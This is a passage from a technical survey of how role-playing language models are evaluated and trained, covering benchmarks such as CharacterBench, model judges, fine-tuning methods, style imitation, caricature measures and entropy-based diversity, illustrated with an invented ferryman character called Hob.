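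Another approach is to give the character a personality test. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In a self-report, the chatbot chooses from the given options as the character. In an interview, it answers open questions, and a second model infers the personality from its answers. Researchers can then compare the result with votes from fans of the character. Questionnaires are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they record how characters describe themselves, and the CHARM results show how far what a model says about a role can differ from how it behaves in that role.

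Most recent studies use a model judge, which reads the profile and the conversation and either gives a grade or picks the better of two replies. A judge doesn't need a reference reply and can assess any of the four parts of fidelity, but it has weaknesses too.

### CharacterBench

In ordinary conversation, most replies reveal nothing about most traits. If the user remarks on the weather, a judge can't tell from the reply whether the character would betray a friend. For *CharacterBench*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote user messages that bring out the trait they want to test. For example, the user asks a character from seventeenth-century England whether he is familiar with computers.

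The benchmark has 22,859 human-annotated samples for 3,956 characters, including fictional heroes, celebrities and everyday people such as friends and psychologists. Seven models wrote the replies. Two annotators scored each one, and a third helped to settle disagreements. The data were originally in Chinese, and GPT-4o translated them into English. The scores cover 11 dimensions:

| Aspect | Dimensions | What a good reply does |
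|---|---|---|
| Memory | Memory consistency | Agrees with what the conversation has established |
| Knowledge | Fact accuracy, boundary consistency | Gets the character's own life right and respects the limits of their world |
| Persona | Attribute consistency, behaviour consistency | Fits the identity, views and manner in the profile |
| Emotion | Emotional self-regulation, empathetic responsiveness | Manages the character's feelings and soothes the user's |
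| Morality | Morality stability, morality robustness | Stays decent when the user, or the profile itself, is toxic |
| Believability | Human-likeness, engagement | Sounds natural and holds the user's interest |

The first three aspects are close to what fidelity means here. The others partly measure something else, and morality robustness can even work against fidelity, because a model scores well on it by reading the profile of a brutal character and playing a decent one. Hob would also lose marks for empathy if he failed to soothe the customs officer. An average over all 11 dimensions therefore mixes fidelity with good behaviour.

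Fact accuracy was the weakest dimension. None of the 18 models tested scored above 3.0 out of 5, though the prompts for these questions contained only a short profile of a celebrity, so the models had to supply the facts from memory. To check CharacterBench as a whole, ten annotators each chatted with ten models and rated them. CharacterBench's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.73 with the annotators' ranking, compared with 0.21 for CharacterEval and 0.38 for SocialBench, two earlier benchmarks. However, the comparison covered only ten models, and CharacterBench's correlation fell to 0.53 for non-fictional characters.

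### Do the scores depend on famous names?

A model may play a well-known character such as Harry Potter well because it learned about him in training. Peng and Chen tested this by replacing the character's name in the prompt with a neutral label and restoring it before scoring. On the character-consistency part of CharacterEval, scored from 1 to 5, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 3.25 to 3.23 and GPT-4o's from 2.88 to 2.79, while Llama 3.1 405B's stayed at 2.91. Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. On a second benchmark, a judge preferred replies written with the name in the prompt more often than those written without it.

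Peng and Chen conclude that names hide a model's true ability, but hiding the name has only a small effect on CharacterEval scores. This is possibly because they removed only the name of the character being played, so a profile could still mention friends called Ron and Hermione. In the same anonymous setting, adding a four-letter personality type to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score by up to 0.17, nearly twice the drop from hiding the name, but did not raise Llama's.

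*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It compares 109 well-known characters with 102 invented by a language model, using profiles of similar length and detail. In single-turn interviews, five models scored at most 0.07 points higher out of 5 on the famous characters. In longer scenes, all five did slightly better with the invented ones, though only one difference was statistically significant. Fame seems to matter little when the profile runs to about 600 words, but it could matter much more with a one-line profile.

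### How well judges agree with people

Reported agreement between model judges and people varies widely. In the CharacterBench study, general-purpose judges such as GPT-4 and GLM-4 had an average correlation of 0.37 to 0.48 with the human scores. For human-likeness in Chinese, GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.12. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained their own judge on the human scores, and its correlation was 0.68 in Chinese and 0.64 in English.

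Newer judges appear to do better. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a study of memory in role-playing systems, GPT-5.1's scores on 200 queries correlated with those of two annotators at 0.82 and 0.84, while the annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.88. Results were less encouraging in *CPO* (2025), a paper on a training method for role-play, where judges chose the better of two conversations. The best judge, DeepSeek-R1, matched the human choice in 73.9% of the cases where all five annotators agreed, and less often where they disagreed.

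A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on the choice of annotators. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 text summaries with those of two groups of people. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, though each group's combined scores were reliable. Role-play leaves at least as much room for taste as summarization. Trained annotators, fans of a novel and people who want company may want different things from the same character, so a judge's agreement with one group is weak evidence that it agrees with the others.

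Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a judge can tell who is speaking, a more basic skill. The judge reads two lines of dialogue and picks the speaker of the second from four or five character profiles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 68.8% of cases, compared with 90.8% for people. The cases were deliberately difficult: in the fiction tracks, the wrong candidates had profiles similar to the right one, and the researchers dropped every case where another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer more than 50% confidence. A judge of fidelity also normally knows which character it is grading, so the result doesn't mean that a third of ordinary judgments are wrong.

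When the models made mistakes, they tended to be relying on surface cues such as speaking style. A judge that does this might give good marks to a Hob who betrays his brother, as long as he still sounds like Hob. Fine-tuning the judges on role-play data did not make them better, and sometimes made them worse.

A model judge can probably detect a large difference between two systems when its scores are averaged over hundreds of replies. It is much less reliable for small differences, or for vague traits that people also disagree about.

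### When fine-tuning made personality worse

In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) fine-tuned two small assistants, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, to talk like people of a given Myers-Briggs type, and got a clear negative result. Myers-Briggs sorts people by four either-or choices, such as extraversion or introversion. Psychologists have criticised its reliability and validity, but it is easy to score.

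The training set had about 582,000 examples. About 87% were online forum posts, labelled with the writer's personality type. The rest were everyday conversations from DailyDialog, labelled by a classifier trained on the forum posts. Krabbe and Shi trained each model with a smaller and a larger version of LoRA.

Each version then wrote 225 conversations between two people of specified types. The scenes were a discussion about who should lead a team meeting, the planning of medical supplies after a disaster, and a quarrel in a supermarket over face masks. Three other models read the conversations and guessed the speakers' types. The table shows how often their combined guess matched the type that the speaker was supposed to have:

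| Model | Extraversion or introversion | Sensing or intuition | Thinking or feeling | Judging or perceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, untuned | 59.6% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Ministral, smaller LoRA | 46.2% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 63.3% |
| Ministral, larger LoRA | 44.9% | 52.4% | 72.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen, untuned | 53.3% | 60.4% | 79.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen, smaller LoRA | 45.8% | 52.9% | 77.8% | 67.3% |
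| Qwen, larger LoRA | 42.9% | 54.9% | 75.8% | 66.9% |

The untuned models did better than the fine-tuned ones on every trait, and all but one of the differences were statistically significant. On extraversion, the fine-tuned models did no better than random guessing would if the types were evenly split.

However, the judges often disagreed with each other. Krabbe and Shi measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common threshold for firm conclusions is 0.8, and no model reached it on any trait. For sensing and intuition, alpha ranged from 0.02 to 0.16, so that column means very little. The test also favors obvious portrayals. An introvert who announces a love of quiet evenings is easy to identify, while a model that plays one more naturally might lose points.

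Even with those reservations, nothing here suggests that the training helped, probably because of the data. An introvert's forum post about a film or a recipe needn't show any introversion. The label describes the writer and not the text, so this is an extreme case of the problem of traits that the scene never shows. Krabbe and Shi also note that forum posts differ from spoken conversation. In one generated dialogue, a speaker who has just criticised somebody harshly says goodbye with a declaration of love, which is more common online than at work.

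### A model that learns from its own fuller profile

*OSPD* (short for on-policy self-distillation) starts from the observation that a model stays in character better with a fuller profile. An untuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.2 out of 100 for consistency with the character when given a full profile of about 2,000 tokens, but 58.1 when given a summary of about 100 tokens. Using the summary lowered the score for the character's identity by only 5 points, but lowered personal history by 26 and knowledge by 29.

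The method is meant to close this gap with a form of on-policy distillation that uses the same model as student and teacher. The student is given only the summary, while the teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, is given the full profile. Suppose the student, playing Hob from a brief summary, answers the customs officer with "Nobody, officer." The full profile includes Hob's habit of saying "sir" to people he dislikes, so after "Nobody," the teacher gives "sir" a high probability and "officer" a low one. Training then makes the student more likely to use "sir" there.

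The loss depends on how sure the teacher is. With π<sub>S</sub> for the student's probabilities and π<sub>T</sub> for the teacher's, it is

$$L = \sum_k \left[(1-\alpha_k)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) + \alpha_k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)\right]$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at token *k*, and α<sub>k</sub> runs from near 0 when the teacher is confident to near 1 when it is unsure. The first term pushes the student towards the teacher's favourite token, which suits a catchphrase or a fact. The second makes the student cover all the options that the teacher considers reasonable, which suits a greeting. The full method also adds an ordinary SFT loss and uses a judge to discard replies that are badly out of character.

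The developers trained mainly on CoSER's book dialogue and compared several methods. Their headline comparison, in which every model reads only the brief summary, gives SFT 3.00 on CharacterBench and OSPD 3.51. An appendix adds the untuned model and the scores with full profiles, and these change the picture:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Score with brief summary | Score with full profile |
|---|---|---|
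| None | 2.91 | 3.81 |
| SFT | 3.00 | 4.23 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 3.39 | 4.35 |
| OSPD | 3.51 | 4.08 |

SFT raised the score by 0.42 when the model could read the full profile, but by only 0.09 when it couldn't. The model had trained with full profiles, so the headline test, which withheld them, was unfamiliar. With the full profile, SFT beat OSPD. On these figures, a developer who can write long profiles would have little reason to choose OSPD, but one whose users type only two sentences about a character would have good reason to. In the table, giving the untuned model a full profile also helped far more than fine-tuning it did.

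These results come from single training runs scored by a model judge, and the CharacterBench average includes the morality and empathy dimensions. Human annotators who read five-turn dialogues confirmed the main comparison, preferring OSPD to SFT in 62.8% of cases and SFT to OSPD in 18.8%.

OSPD's advantage grew in longer conversations. Between 10 and 60 turns, consistency with the profile fell from 88.2 to 83.0 for OSPD, from 86.0 to 74.0 for reinforcement learning and from 82.0 to 60.0 for SFT. By turn 32, the SFT version of Holmes was describing a generic morning routine of breakfast and the newspaper. OSPD trains on conversations of up to 40 turns that the student itself has written, so the student gets practice at recovering from its own small errors. Replacing these with conversations from another source lowered the CharacterBench score to 3.29, the largest loss from removing any one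 component.

OSPD kept its lead of about half a point over SFT on characters who weren't in the training data, so the model can't only have "internalized" knowledge of the characters, as its developers say. Training on other characters' profiles couldn't have taught it these characters' histories. More likely, it learned to fill out a brief description with specific details from its pretraining data. For Holmes, this produces details such as his monograph on tobacco ash, but for a character the user has just invented, the model has to make the details up. The developers noticed that when a question went beyond the profile, the model sometimes made up a confident but incorrect answer.

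### Why the results differ

SFT helped models stay in character in some experiments, but had no effect or made them worse at it in others. Much of this variation comes from how closely the training resembled the test.

In *ACTOR*, CoSER 8B (Llama 3.1 8B trained on book dialogue) chose a character's next action correctly from four options in 57.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the untuned Llama. In open-ended scenes, however, CoSER scored 19.8 and the untuned Llama 7.4. The scenes follow the format of CoSER's training data, with speech, actions and thoughts, while the multiple-choice test requires a model to weigh up a profile and follow instructions.

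ACTOR's developers instead trained Llama on pairs of actions, one from the book and one that was plausible in the situation but wrong for the character. Accuracy rose to 78.0%, and rose by 7 points on books left out of training. Since a language model wrote the wrong actions for both training and test, some of this gain may come from learning to recognise machine-written alternatives. That can't explain the whole gain, because the score in open-ended scenes also rose, from 7.4 to 17.3.

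Fine-tuning reduced drift in *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates speakers in civic meetings. On one measure of how much a persona changes between early and late turns, the average fell from 0.128 to 0.080, with an improvement in 12 of 18 comparisons. A similar match with the training data may explain this. The training examples included earlier dialogue, so simulated meetings looked more like them as they went on.

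Whether the characters are new seems to matter less. In the OSPD experiments, the SFT model lost 0.08 points on unseen characters from familiar genres and 0.17 on those from new genres, while cutting the profile to a summary reduced the benefit of SFT by 0.33. Wang and colleagues' CoSER models also improved on books outside their training set.

Data quality can matter more than quantity. Krabbe and Shi's 582,000 weakly labelled examples made their models worse, while *PersonaArena* reports that SFT on its far smaller set of selected examples improved role-play on unseen personas. Preference training then added another 5.2%.

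The starting model also matters, because some models have already learned what they could learn from the new data. Zhou, Huang and colleagues took CharacterGLM-6B, which already specialised in role-play, and fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring replies in CharacterBench. Annotators who chatted with both versions preferred the new one in 38.4% of turns and the old one in 38.7%. Preference training did help, and annotators preferred the resulting model in 42.2% of turns and the original in 34.3%. Such a model may have little left to learn from good examples alone, whereas it can also learn from preference pairs which of its own replies to avoid.

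SFT can help stronger models too. Llama 70B gained about as much from CoSER's data as Llama 8B did. How much SFT helps may depend more on what the starting model has already learned, including from its training as an assistant, than on its size.

### The parts of a profile that models fail to play

Assistant training leaves models weaker at playing immoral characters, which Jun and colleagues found by varying the profile instead of the model. They divided each of their 211 profiles into 28 fields covering personal attributes, personality traits, relationships, motivations and abilities. Rewriting these structured profiles as continuous prose made little difference to the scores of five general-purpose models, but the character's morality had a large effect. Immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 points lower than moral ones out of 5 in interviews, and 5.9 to 9.2 points lower out of 100 in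 longer scenes.

One of the interview test's five criteria rewards replies for avoiding toxic language, which biases the test against villains. The scene test has no such criterion but shows the same pattern. Rewriting a good character as a bad one also lowered the scene score by about 20 points for both models tested, so the gap isn't explained only by which characters happened to be villains.

When the character was immoral, the models still portrayed traits such as extraversion fairly well, but they did worst on motivations, especially goals and moral values. A model can play a corrupt customs officer as loud and sure of himself, then have him let Hob go out of kindness. The model gets his decision wrong more than his personality, and a judge who looks mainly at his manner could easily miss the error.

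Preference training for assistants seems to make models worse at playing immoral characters. Jun and colleagues compared OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, before and after DPO. The fidelity score for scenes with mostly moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7, but for scenes with mostly immoral characters it fell from 13.4 to 7.0. This DPO taught general assistant behaviour, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from preference training on role-play. But a developer who starts from a finished assistant may have to undo some of its training before it can play a villain.

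Jun and colleagues found a way to recover much of the loss without any fine-tuning. At each token, the model computes its scores for the possible next tokens twice, once with the full profile (*z*<sub>full</sub>) and once with a version that leaves out the immoral fields (*z*<sub>clean</sub>). It then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{z} = z_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{clean}})$$

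With α set to 1, the fidelity score for scenes with mostly immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral Small. The models' parameters stayed the same, so the models already had at least part of the ability to play these characters.

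## How a character speaks: style, length and exaggeration

A judge that relies on speaking style may score a Hob who betrays his brother highly, so it helps to separate how he speaks from what he decides. Style means the features of a reply that can change while its content stays the same, such as word choice, sentence length, forms of address, punctuation and the small actions some characters perform between lines.

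### The same answer in two voices

Suppose the customs officer asks whether the ferry ran last night. The answer is that it ran, that the fog was thick and that nobody crossed after ten. Here Hob and a bishop who was at the landing stage each give it:

| | Hob | The bishop |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | (coils a rope) "She ran, sir. Thick fog. Nobody after ten." | "Why, most certainly it ran, my dear fellow, though the fog was dreadfully thick, and after ten o'clock not a soul came aboard!" |
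| Length | 8 spoken words in three sentences | 23 words in one sentence |
| Form of address | "sir" | "my dear fellow" |
| Marked action | Coils a rope | None |

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, write this split as a formula. An author *a* has a distribution *C<sub>a</sub>* over things to write about, and a distribution *S<sub>a</sub>*(*t* | *c*) over the texts *t* that could express content *c*. The author's actual texts come from both:

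$$T_a(t) = \int S_a(t \mid c)\, dC_a(c)$$

*S<sub>a</sub>* is the style, which is hard to isolate because a corpus contains only samples from *T<sub>a</sub>*. Hob's lines are full of fog and rope as well as short sentences, and the text doesn't show which of these should carry over to a conversation about bread. Even in principle, style can't be separated completely from content. Hob says "sir" only to people he dislikes, so the word also gives the officer information.

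Profiles tend to describe style in a few phrases. The template in the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) has a field for tone, common phrases and communication patterns. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026), Gollum's profile describes his speech as twitchy and suspicious and lists three catchphrases, including "My precious." Such descriptions mostly cover habits that are easy to name, and rarely cover how often a character uses a catchphrase or when he leaves it out.

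### Measuring style

The simplest measures count features, such as words per sentence, exclamation marks or short sequences of letters and punctuation. Counts are easy to check, but they ignore where a feature occurs. A chatbot playing Hob could say "sir" the right number of times but say it to his niece instead of the officer. Word counts also reflect what a character talks about. Hob often says "fog", for example, because of his job. Replacing each word with its part of speech removes most of that content, since "thick fog" and "warm bread" both become an adjective followed by a noun.

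Style embeddings are an alternative. A network is trained to turn texts into vectors that are close together for the same author and far apart for different authors, while relying as little as possible on topic. Wang, Lau and colleagues tested two such embeddings on identifying a passage's author. With ten news writers, the embeddings had accuracies of 18% and 21%, compared with 10% for guessing. A Llama model fine-tuned on labelled passages reached 86%.

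The comparison favours the fine-tuned model because it could also use each writer's favourite topics. But when the researchers suppressed much of the content information inside the model, its accuracy rose to 96%, so the passages probably contained much stylistic evidence that the embeddings missed.

Role-play studies often use a model to judge how a character speaks. The rubric for tone in *Video2Roleplay* (2025) awards 81 to 100 points to a response that matches the character's typical tone and catchphrases without deviation. None of its scoring bands mentions overuse of catchphrases.

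### How much style a model learns

Fine-tuning can make simple changes to a chatbot's style with little data. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, aimed for replies that would sound natural when spoken aloud. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 synthetic examples produced a high share of conversational replies and worked better than a system prompt, with no measured loss of content. Fine-tuning also changes reply length easily. For example, training on the lines from novels in CharacterCraft made a model's replies much shorter.

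An individual's voice is harder to learn than a general tone, but fine-tuning also helps with it. *REALTALK* (2025), which uses three weeks of real chats, reports that fine-tuning a model on one person's messages brought it closer to that person in features such as sentiment and empathy, but barely made the content of its messages more similar. *IMPersona* (2025), a study of models that imitate people in text messages, used LoRA because full fine-tuning more often made the model change the subject at random.

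Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Profile*, built CharacterBot, a model of the Chinese writer Lu Xun, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first trained it to predict the text of 638 essays. Each essay appeared in its original form and in a third-person version ("Lu Xun discusses…"), which was meant to connect the opinions with their author. They then trained it on three tasks, with about 1,900 examples of each: answering multiple-choice questions about the essays, answering open questions as Lu Xun, and rewriting neutral sentences in his style.

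Their variant of LoRA, CharLoRA, splits the added matrices between these tasks. For task *i*, a layer with input *x* computes

$$h_i = W_0x + B_iAx$$

where *W*<sub>0</sub> is the frozen original matrix. All three tasks share *A*, which is supposed to hold what they have in common, including the author's voice, while each has its own *B<sub>i</sub>* for its particular demands. A model judge and two people with literary training scored the results:

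| Model | Answers, judge (1–5) | Answers, people (1–5) | Rewriting, judge (0–1) | Rewriting, people (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 2.82 | not rated | 0.46 | not rated |
| GPT-4o | 2.54 | 3.15 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Tongyi Xingchen, a role-play service | 2.82 | 2.67 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| CharacterBot | 2.89 | 3.55 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Training doubled the model's success at rewriting but made almost no difference to the style of its answers to open questions, according to the judge's scores. The training targets may explain the difference. The rewriting targets were Lu Xun's own sentences, whereas the target answers to the open questions were imitations that GPT-4o wrote from his essays.

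The rewriting score may also be inflated. The test sentences come from the same essays, and the paper doesn't describe holding any essays out of the first stage, so CharacterBot had probably already been trained on the original sentences it was asked to reconstruct. The human scores don't show how much the training helped, because nobody rated the untuned Qwen. They do show that the judge is unreliable on style, because it scored GPT-4o's answers below Tongyi Xingchen's, while people scored them well above.

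*A Multi-Task Role-Playing Agent Capable of Imitating Character Linguistic Styles* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, StyleRPA, that learned many voices at once. GPT-4o gave generic replies when asked to invent content and imitate somebody in the same step, so the researchers gave it a finished answer and had it work out how the person would phrase it before writing the reply. The dataset covers seven tasks, from chat to product descriptions, and includes 485 real people with at least three quotations each and 947 with none. For someone without quotations, StyleRPA reads those of a similar person.

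The researchers trained Qwen2-7B on this data and had GPT-4o judge its replies against GPT-4o's own. StyleRPA won 52.2% of comparisons overall and 44.0% in dialogue. These results are less impressive than they sound, because GPT-4o also wrote the training replies and a perfect copy of it would win about half the time. A more informative result is that removing the quotations cut the win rate from 53.5% to 33.6% for people who had them, which suggests that a few real lines convey a voice much better than biographical facts do.

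### Learning the subject along with the voice

Training a model on one speaker's words can also teach it that speaker's topics. Wang, Lau and colleagues asked several systems to write a passage with specified content in the style of one of 30 literary authors. They measured style by whether six classifiers attributed the passage to the right author, and copying by how much the passage overlapped with that author's texts in the training data.

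| Method | Style | Requested content kept | Overlap with training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

Plain fine-tuning captured much more of the style than prompting did, but it left out a large part of the requested content and copied more. For example, a Hob trained this way might answer a question about bread with a remark about the tide.

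EDITORS, the researchers' own method, tries to stop the model from learning an author's subjects. A language model first rewrites the training passages as plain statements with no particular style. The developers train a LoRA on these statements and find the *k* directions in each layer's input that it uses most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix *V*, they replace the layer's input *x* with

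$$x' = (I - VV^\top)\,x$$

which removes the part of *x* that lies along them. They then discard the first LoRA and train a second one on the author's real text with these reduced inputs. Raising *k* from 4 to 16 increased the content score from 54.7 to 69.5 and changed the style score only modestly. Four of the six classifiers were themselves built with EDITORS, which could favour it, although all six ranked the systems consistently.

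### Phrasing inherited from another model

If GPT-4o writes the lines for both Hob and the bishop, the two may use different vocabulary and still share GPT-4o's habits. A model trained on those lines with supervised fine-tuning would learn the habits well, because it can easily predict a phrase that appears in every character's replies without using the character's profile.

Language models have recognisable habits. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a small classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4.1 mini with 79% accuracy from word use alone. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues showed that such habits pass to a student model. They trained GPT-2, a small early model, on the outputs of one of five larger models and tried to work out which. Overall similarity between texts was almost useless for this, but a classifier that used common sequences of four parts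 of speech identified the right teacher in 51% to 71% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. Word sequences did slightly worse on most tasks. The student therefore inherits some of its teacher's sentence structure, which a developer can't remove by deleting overused words.

Later training doesn't necessarily remove the style a model picks up from its teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 publicly released models through several training stages. On mathematics prompts, the teacher's sentence patterns appeared after fine-tuning on its outputs and were still detectable at every later stage, including preference training and reinforcement learning. In other tests, further supervised fine-tuning could make the original teacher impossible to identify. A developer who wants to remove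 a teacher's style might therefore do better with supervised fine-tuning on human-written dialogue than with preference training alone.

These experiments used summaries, mathematics and ordinary chat, so they don't measure how strongly the effect appears in role-play. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) offers a closer parallel. Its models learned to express likes and dislikes about animals through fixed answer templates. Words typical of the "dislike" template, such as "unpleasant" and "avoid", then became more frequent in other outputs, whichever animal the model had learned about. Their frequency rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 in Qwen models and 1.3 to 1.5 in Llama models. A character corpus with a uniform machine-written style could plausibly have the same effect on every character.

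*PersonaArena* includes a possible example of this. Henry, a practical supermarket owner waiting at a garage about his tyres, starts to speak of a "shared timeline" and the room's "calibrated rhythm", and keeps returning to these phrases. Nothing in his persona accounts for them, and they sound like a language model's imitation of literary writing.

### Too much of a character

A model can also overdo traits that do belong to the character. Hob might call the officer "sir" in every sentence, mention the fog in every reply and never say more than four words at a time. Each habit fits his profile, so a judge who checks the replies against the profile would give them high marks.

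*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced a measure of such caricature, based on Perkins's (1975) definition that a caricature exaggerates the features that set its subject apart. A simulation counts as a caricature if a classifier can tell it from a generic reply and it exaggerates what is distinctive about the persona.

To measure exaggeration, the model writes three sets of texts. One comes from the persona on a given topic, such as Hob on bread. The other two are baselines: an unspecified person on bread, and Hob with no topic. The researchers find the words that distinguish the two baselines and use their embeddings to construct an axis *V*, which runs from the topic towards the persona. With *S<sub>p,t</sub>* for Hob on bread, *S<sub>t</sub>* for anyone on bread and *S<sub>p</sub>* for Hob on nothing in particular, the score is

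$$\frac{\cos(S_{p,t}, V) - \cos(S_t, V)}{\cos(S_p, V) - \cos(S_t, V)}$$

where each cosine is an average over 100 texts. A score near 0 means that Hob talks about bread as anyone would. A score near 1 means that he might as well not have heard the question.

Cheng and colleagues applied this measure to GPT-4 playing members of social groups. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. When the topic was computers, a simulated nonbinary person wrote about identity and activism, while an unspecified "person" wrote about computers. The study didn't test the measure on fictional characters, and it may suit them less well because it mainly detects when a persona crowds out the topic. If Hob discusses bread properly but says "sir" eleven times, he might get a low caricature score. The measure also doesn't establish how much persona is normal.

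Bao and colleagues (2026), in *EVAL4SIM*, take that level from human conversation. Their reference is Persona-Chat, in which crowdworkers played short personas. A search system reads a persona and tries to find the matching conversation among up to 1,000 others. If it succeeds less often than with the human chats, the simulated speakers reveal too little of their personas, and if it succeeds more often, they are probably announcing them. With *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* for the search scores on human and simulated chats at each level of difficulty, and *w<sub>i</sub>* for weights, the similarity is

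$$\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i b_i}{\max\left(\sum_i w_i a_i^2,\ \sum_i w_i b_i^2\right)}$$

The result is 0.5 whether the simulated scores are all half the human ones or all double them. A model therefore can't improve its result by having Hob declare in every reply that he is a ferryman.

Bao and colleagues tested two existing synthetic datasets and eight prompted models, none of them fine-tuned on characters. Gemma 3 12B came closest to the human pattern, with a score of 0.98. A synthetic dataset whose speakers revealed too little scored lowest, at 0.81. The simulated conversations most clearly exceeded the human ones in how smoothly they ran, with 22% to 46% of replies following logically from the previous message, compared with 16% in human chats. All eight prompted models also wrote longer messages than the crowdworkers, averaging up to 22 words against 12.

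A third part of EVAL4SIM, which checks whether each speaker has a recognisable style, is much less convincing. It uses four-character strings of text to decide whether two samples come from the same speaker. On the human chats its AUC was only 0.44, where 0.5 is chance. Because the test can't recognise human speakers, matching the human score is no evidence that a chatbot's style is human-like.

### When exaggeration is a fault

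Gollum's creator gave him a strange grammar and a famous catchphrase, so a chatbot that toned him down to sound like a crowdworker in an ordinary chat would play him badly. Cheng and colleagues are concerned with simulations of real groups, where caricature misleads researchers and spreads stereotypes. They accept that believability can be a useful standard in entertainment.

For a fictional character, a better comparison is with the source. EVAL4SIM can use any conversations with labelled speakers as its reference, so a developer could replace Persona-Chat with dialogue from the novel or script. If Gollum says "My precious" in one line out of twenty in the source but in every second reply from the chatbot, the chatbot is exaggerating him. Matching the frequency isn't enough, though, because comic habits depend on when the character uses them. Hob's "sir" is funny because he saves it for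 people he dislikes, and a model that also says it to his niece spoils the joke even if it uses the word as often as he does.

A character invented by a user has no source to compare with, so the user's taste has to decide how exaggerated the speech should be. Some users will want a more exaggerated Hob than others. Even they may tire of him sooner than they expect, because a habit that works in one scene of a novel is repeated over hundreds of replies in a chat.

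## Variety of wording within one character

People who chat with the same character for weeks notice when it repeats itself. Some repetition is part of the character, like Hob's "sir", and some happens only because a phrase is the model's most probable choice. Within-character diversity is easily confused with the variety across everything a model writes for all its characters, which can stay the same even when the characters no longer sound different from one another.

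### Splitting the total into two parts

Information theory measures variety as entropy. For possible replies with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is 0 if the model always gives the same reply, and 1 if it chooses between two replies as if by tossing a coin. When one model plays several characters, the entropy of all its replies splits exactly into two parts:

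$$H(\text{reply}) = H(\text{reply} \mid \text{character}) + I(\text{reply};\ \text{character})$$

The first part, which corresponds to within-character diversity, is the entropy that remains once you know who is speaking, averaged over the characters. The second is the mutual information, or how much knowing the speaker reduces uncertainty about the reply, and it corresponds to between-character difference.

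Suppose Hob and the bishop each greet half of the passengers at the landing stage, and only two greetings exist, "Morning" and "Good day to you".

| How they greet people | Total (bits) | Within each character | Between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses his own greeting 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Each uses both greetings equally often | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each always uses his own greeting | 1 | 0 | 1 |
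| Both say "Morning" 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the first row, each man's entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. The total is 1 bit because each greeting makes up half of all the greetings. In the second row, the model ignores the profile, so nobody could tell from a greeting who gave it, but the total is still 1 bit. A developer who tracked only the total would see no change between the rows, and one who tracked only within-character diversity would see that diversity roughly double.

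Within-character diversity can be split again in the same way:

$$H(\text{reply} \mid \text{character}) = H(\text{reply} \mid \text{character}, \text{question}) + I(\text{reply};\ \text{question} \mid \text{character})$$

The first term on the right is how much Hob's answer varies when the officer asks the same question twenty times. The second is how much his answers depend on what people ask him. If Hob has a different fixed answer to each of a hundred equally common questions, the first term is zero and the second is 6.6 bits. A user who never asks the same thing twice would find him varied, but one who restarts the conversation and repeats a question would hear the same line again. Experiments that sample one prompt many times measure the first term, while those that look for repetition across a conversation depend heavily on the second.

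### Counting words and phrases

A model can give too many different replies to list, so most studies count words and phrases in a sample. The oldest measure is the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. Distinct-*n* does the same for sequences of *n* words, so distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

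Both measures have a well-known flaw, which *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of evaluation methods, explains for the type-token ratio. As a text gets longer, the next word is less and less likely to be new, so the ratio falls. A small count shows the effect:

| Hob's reply | Words | Different words | Type-token ratio | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fog crossed, sir. I took its penny and asked no name." | 11 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
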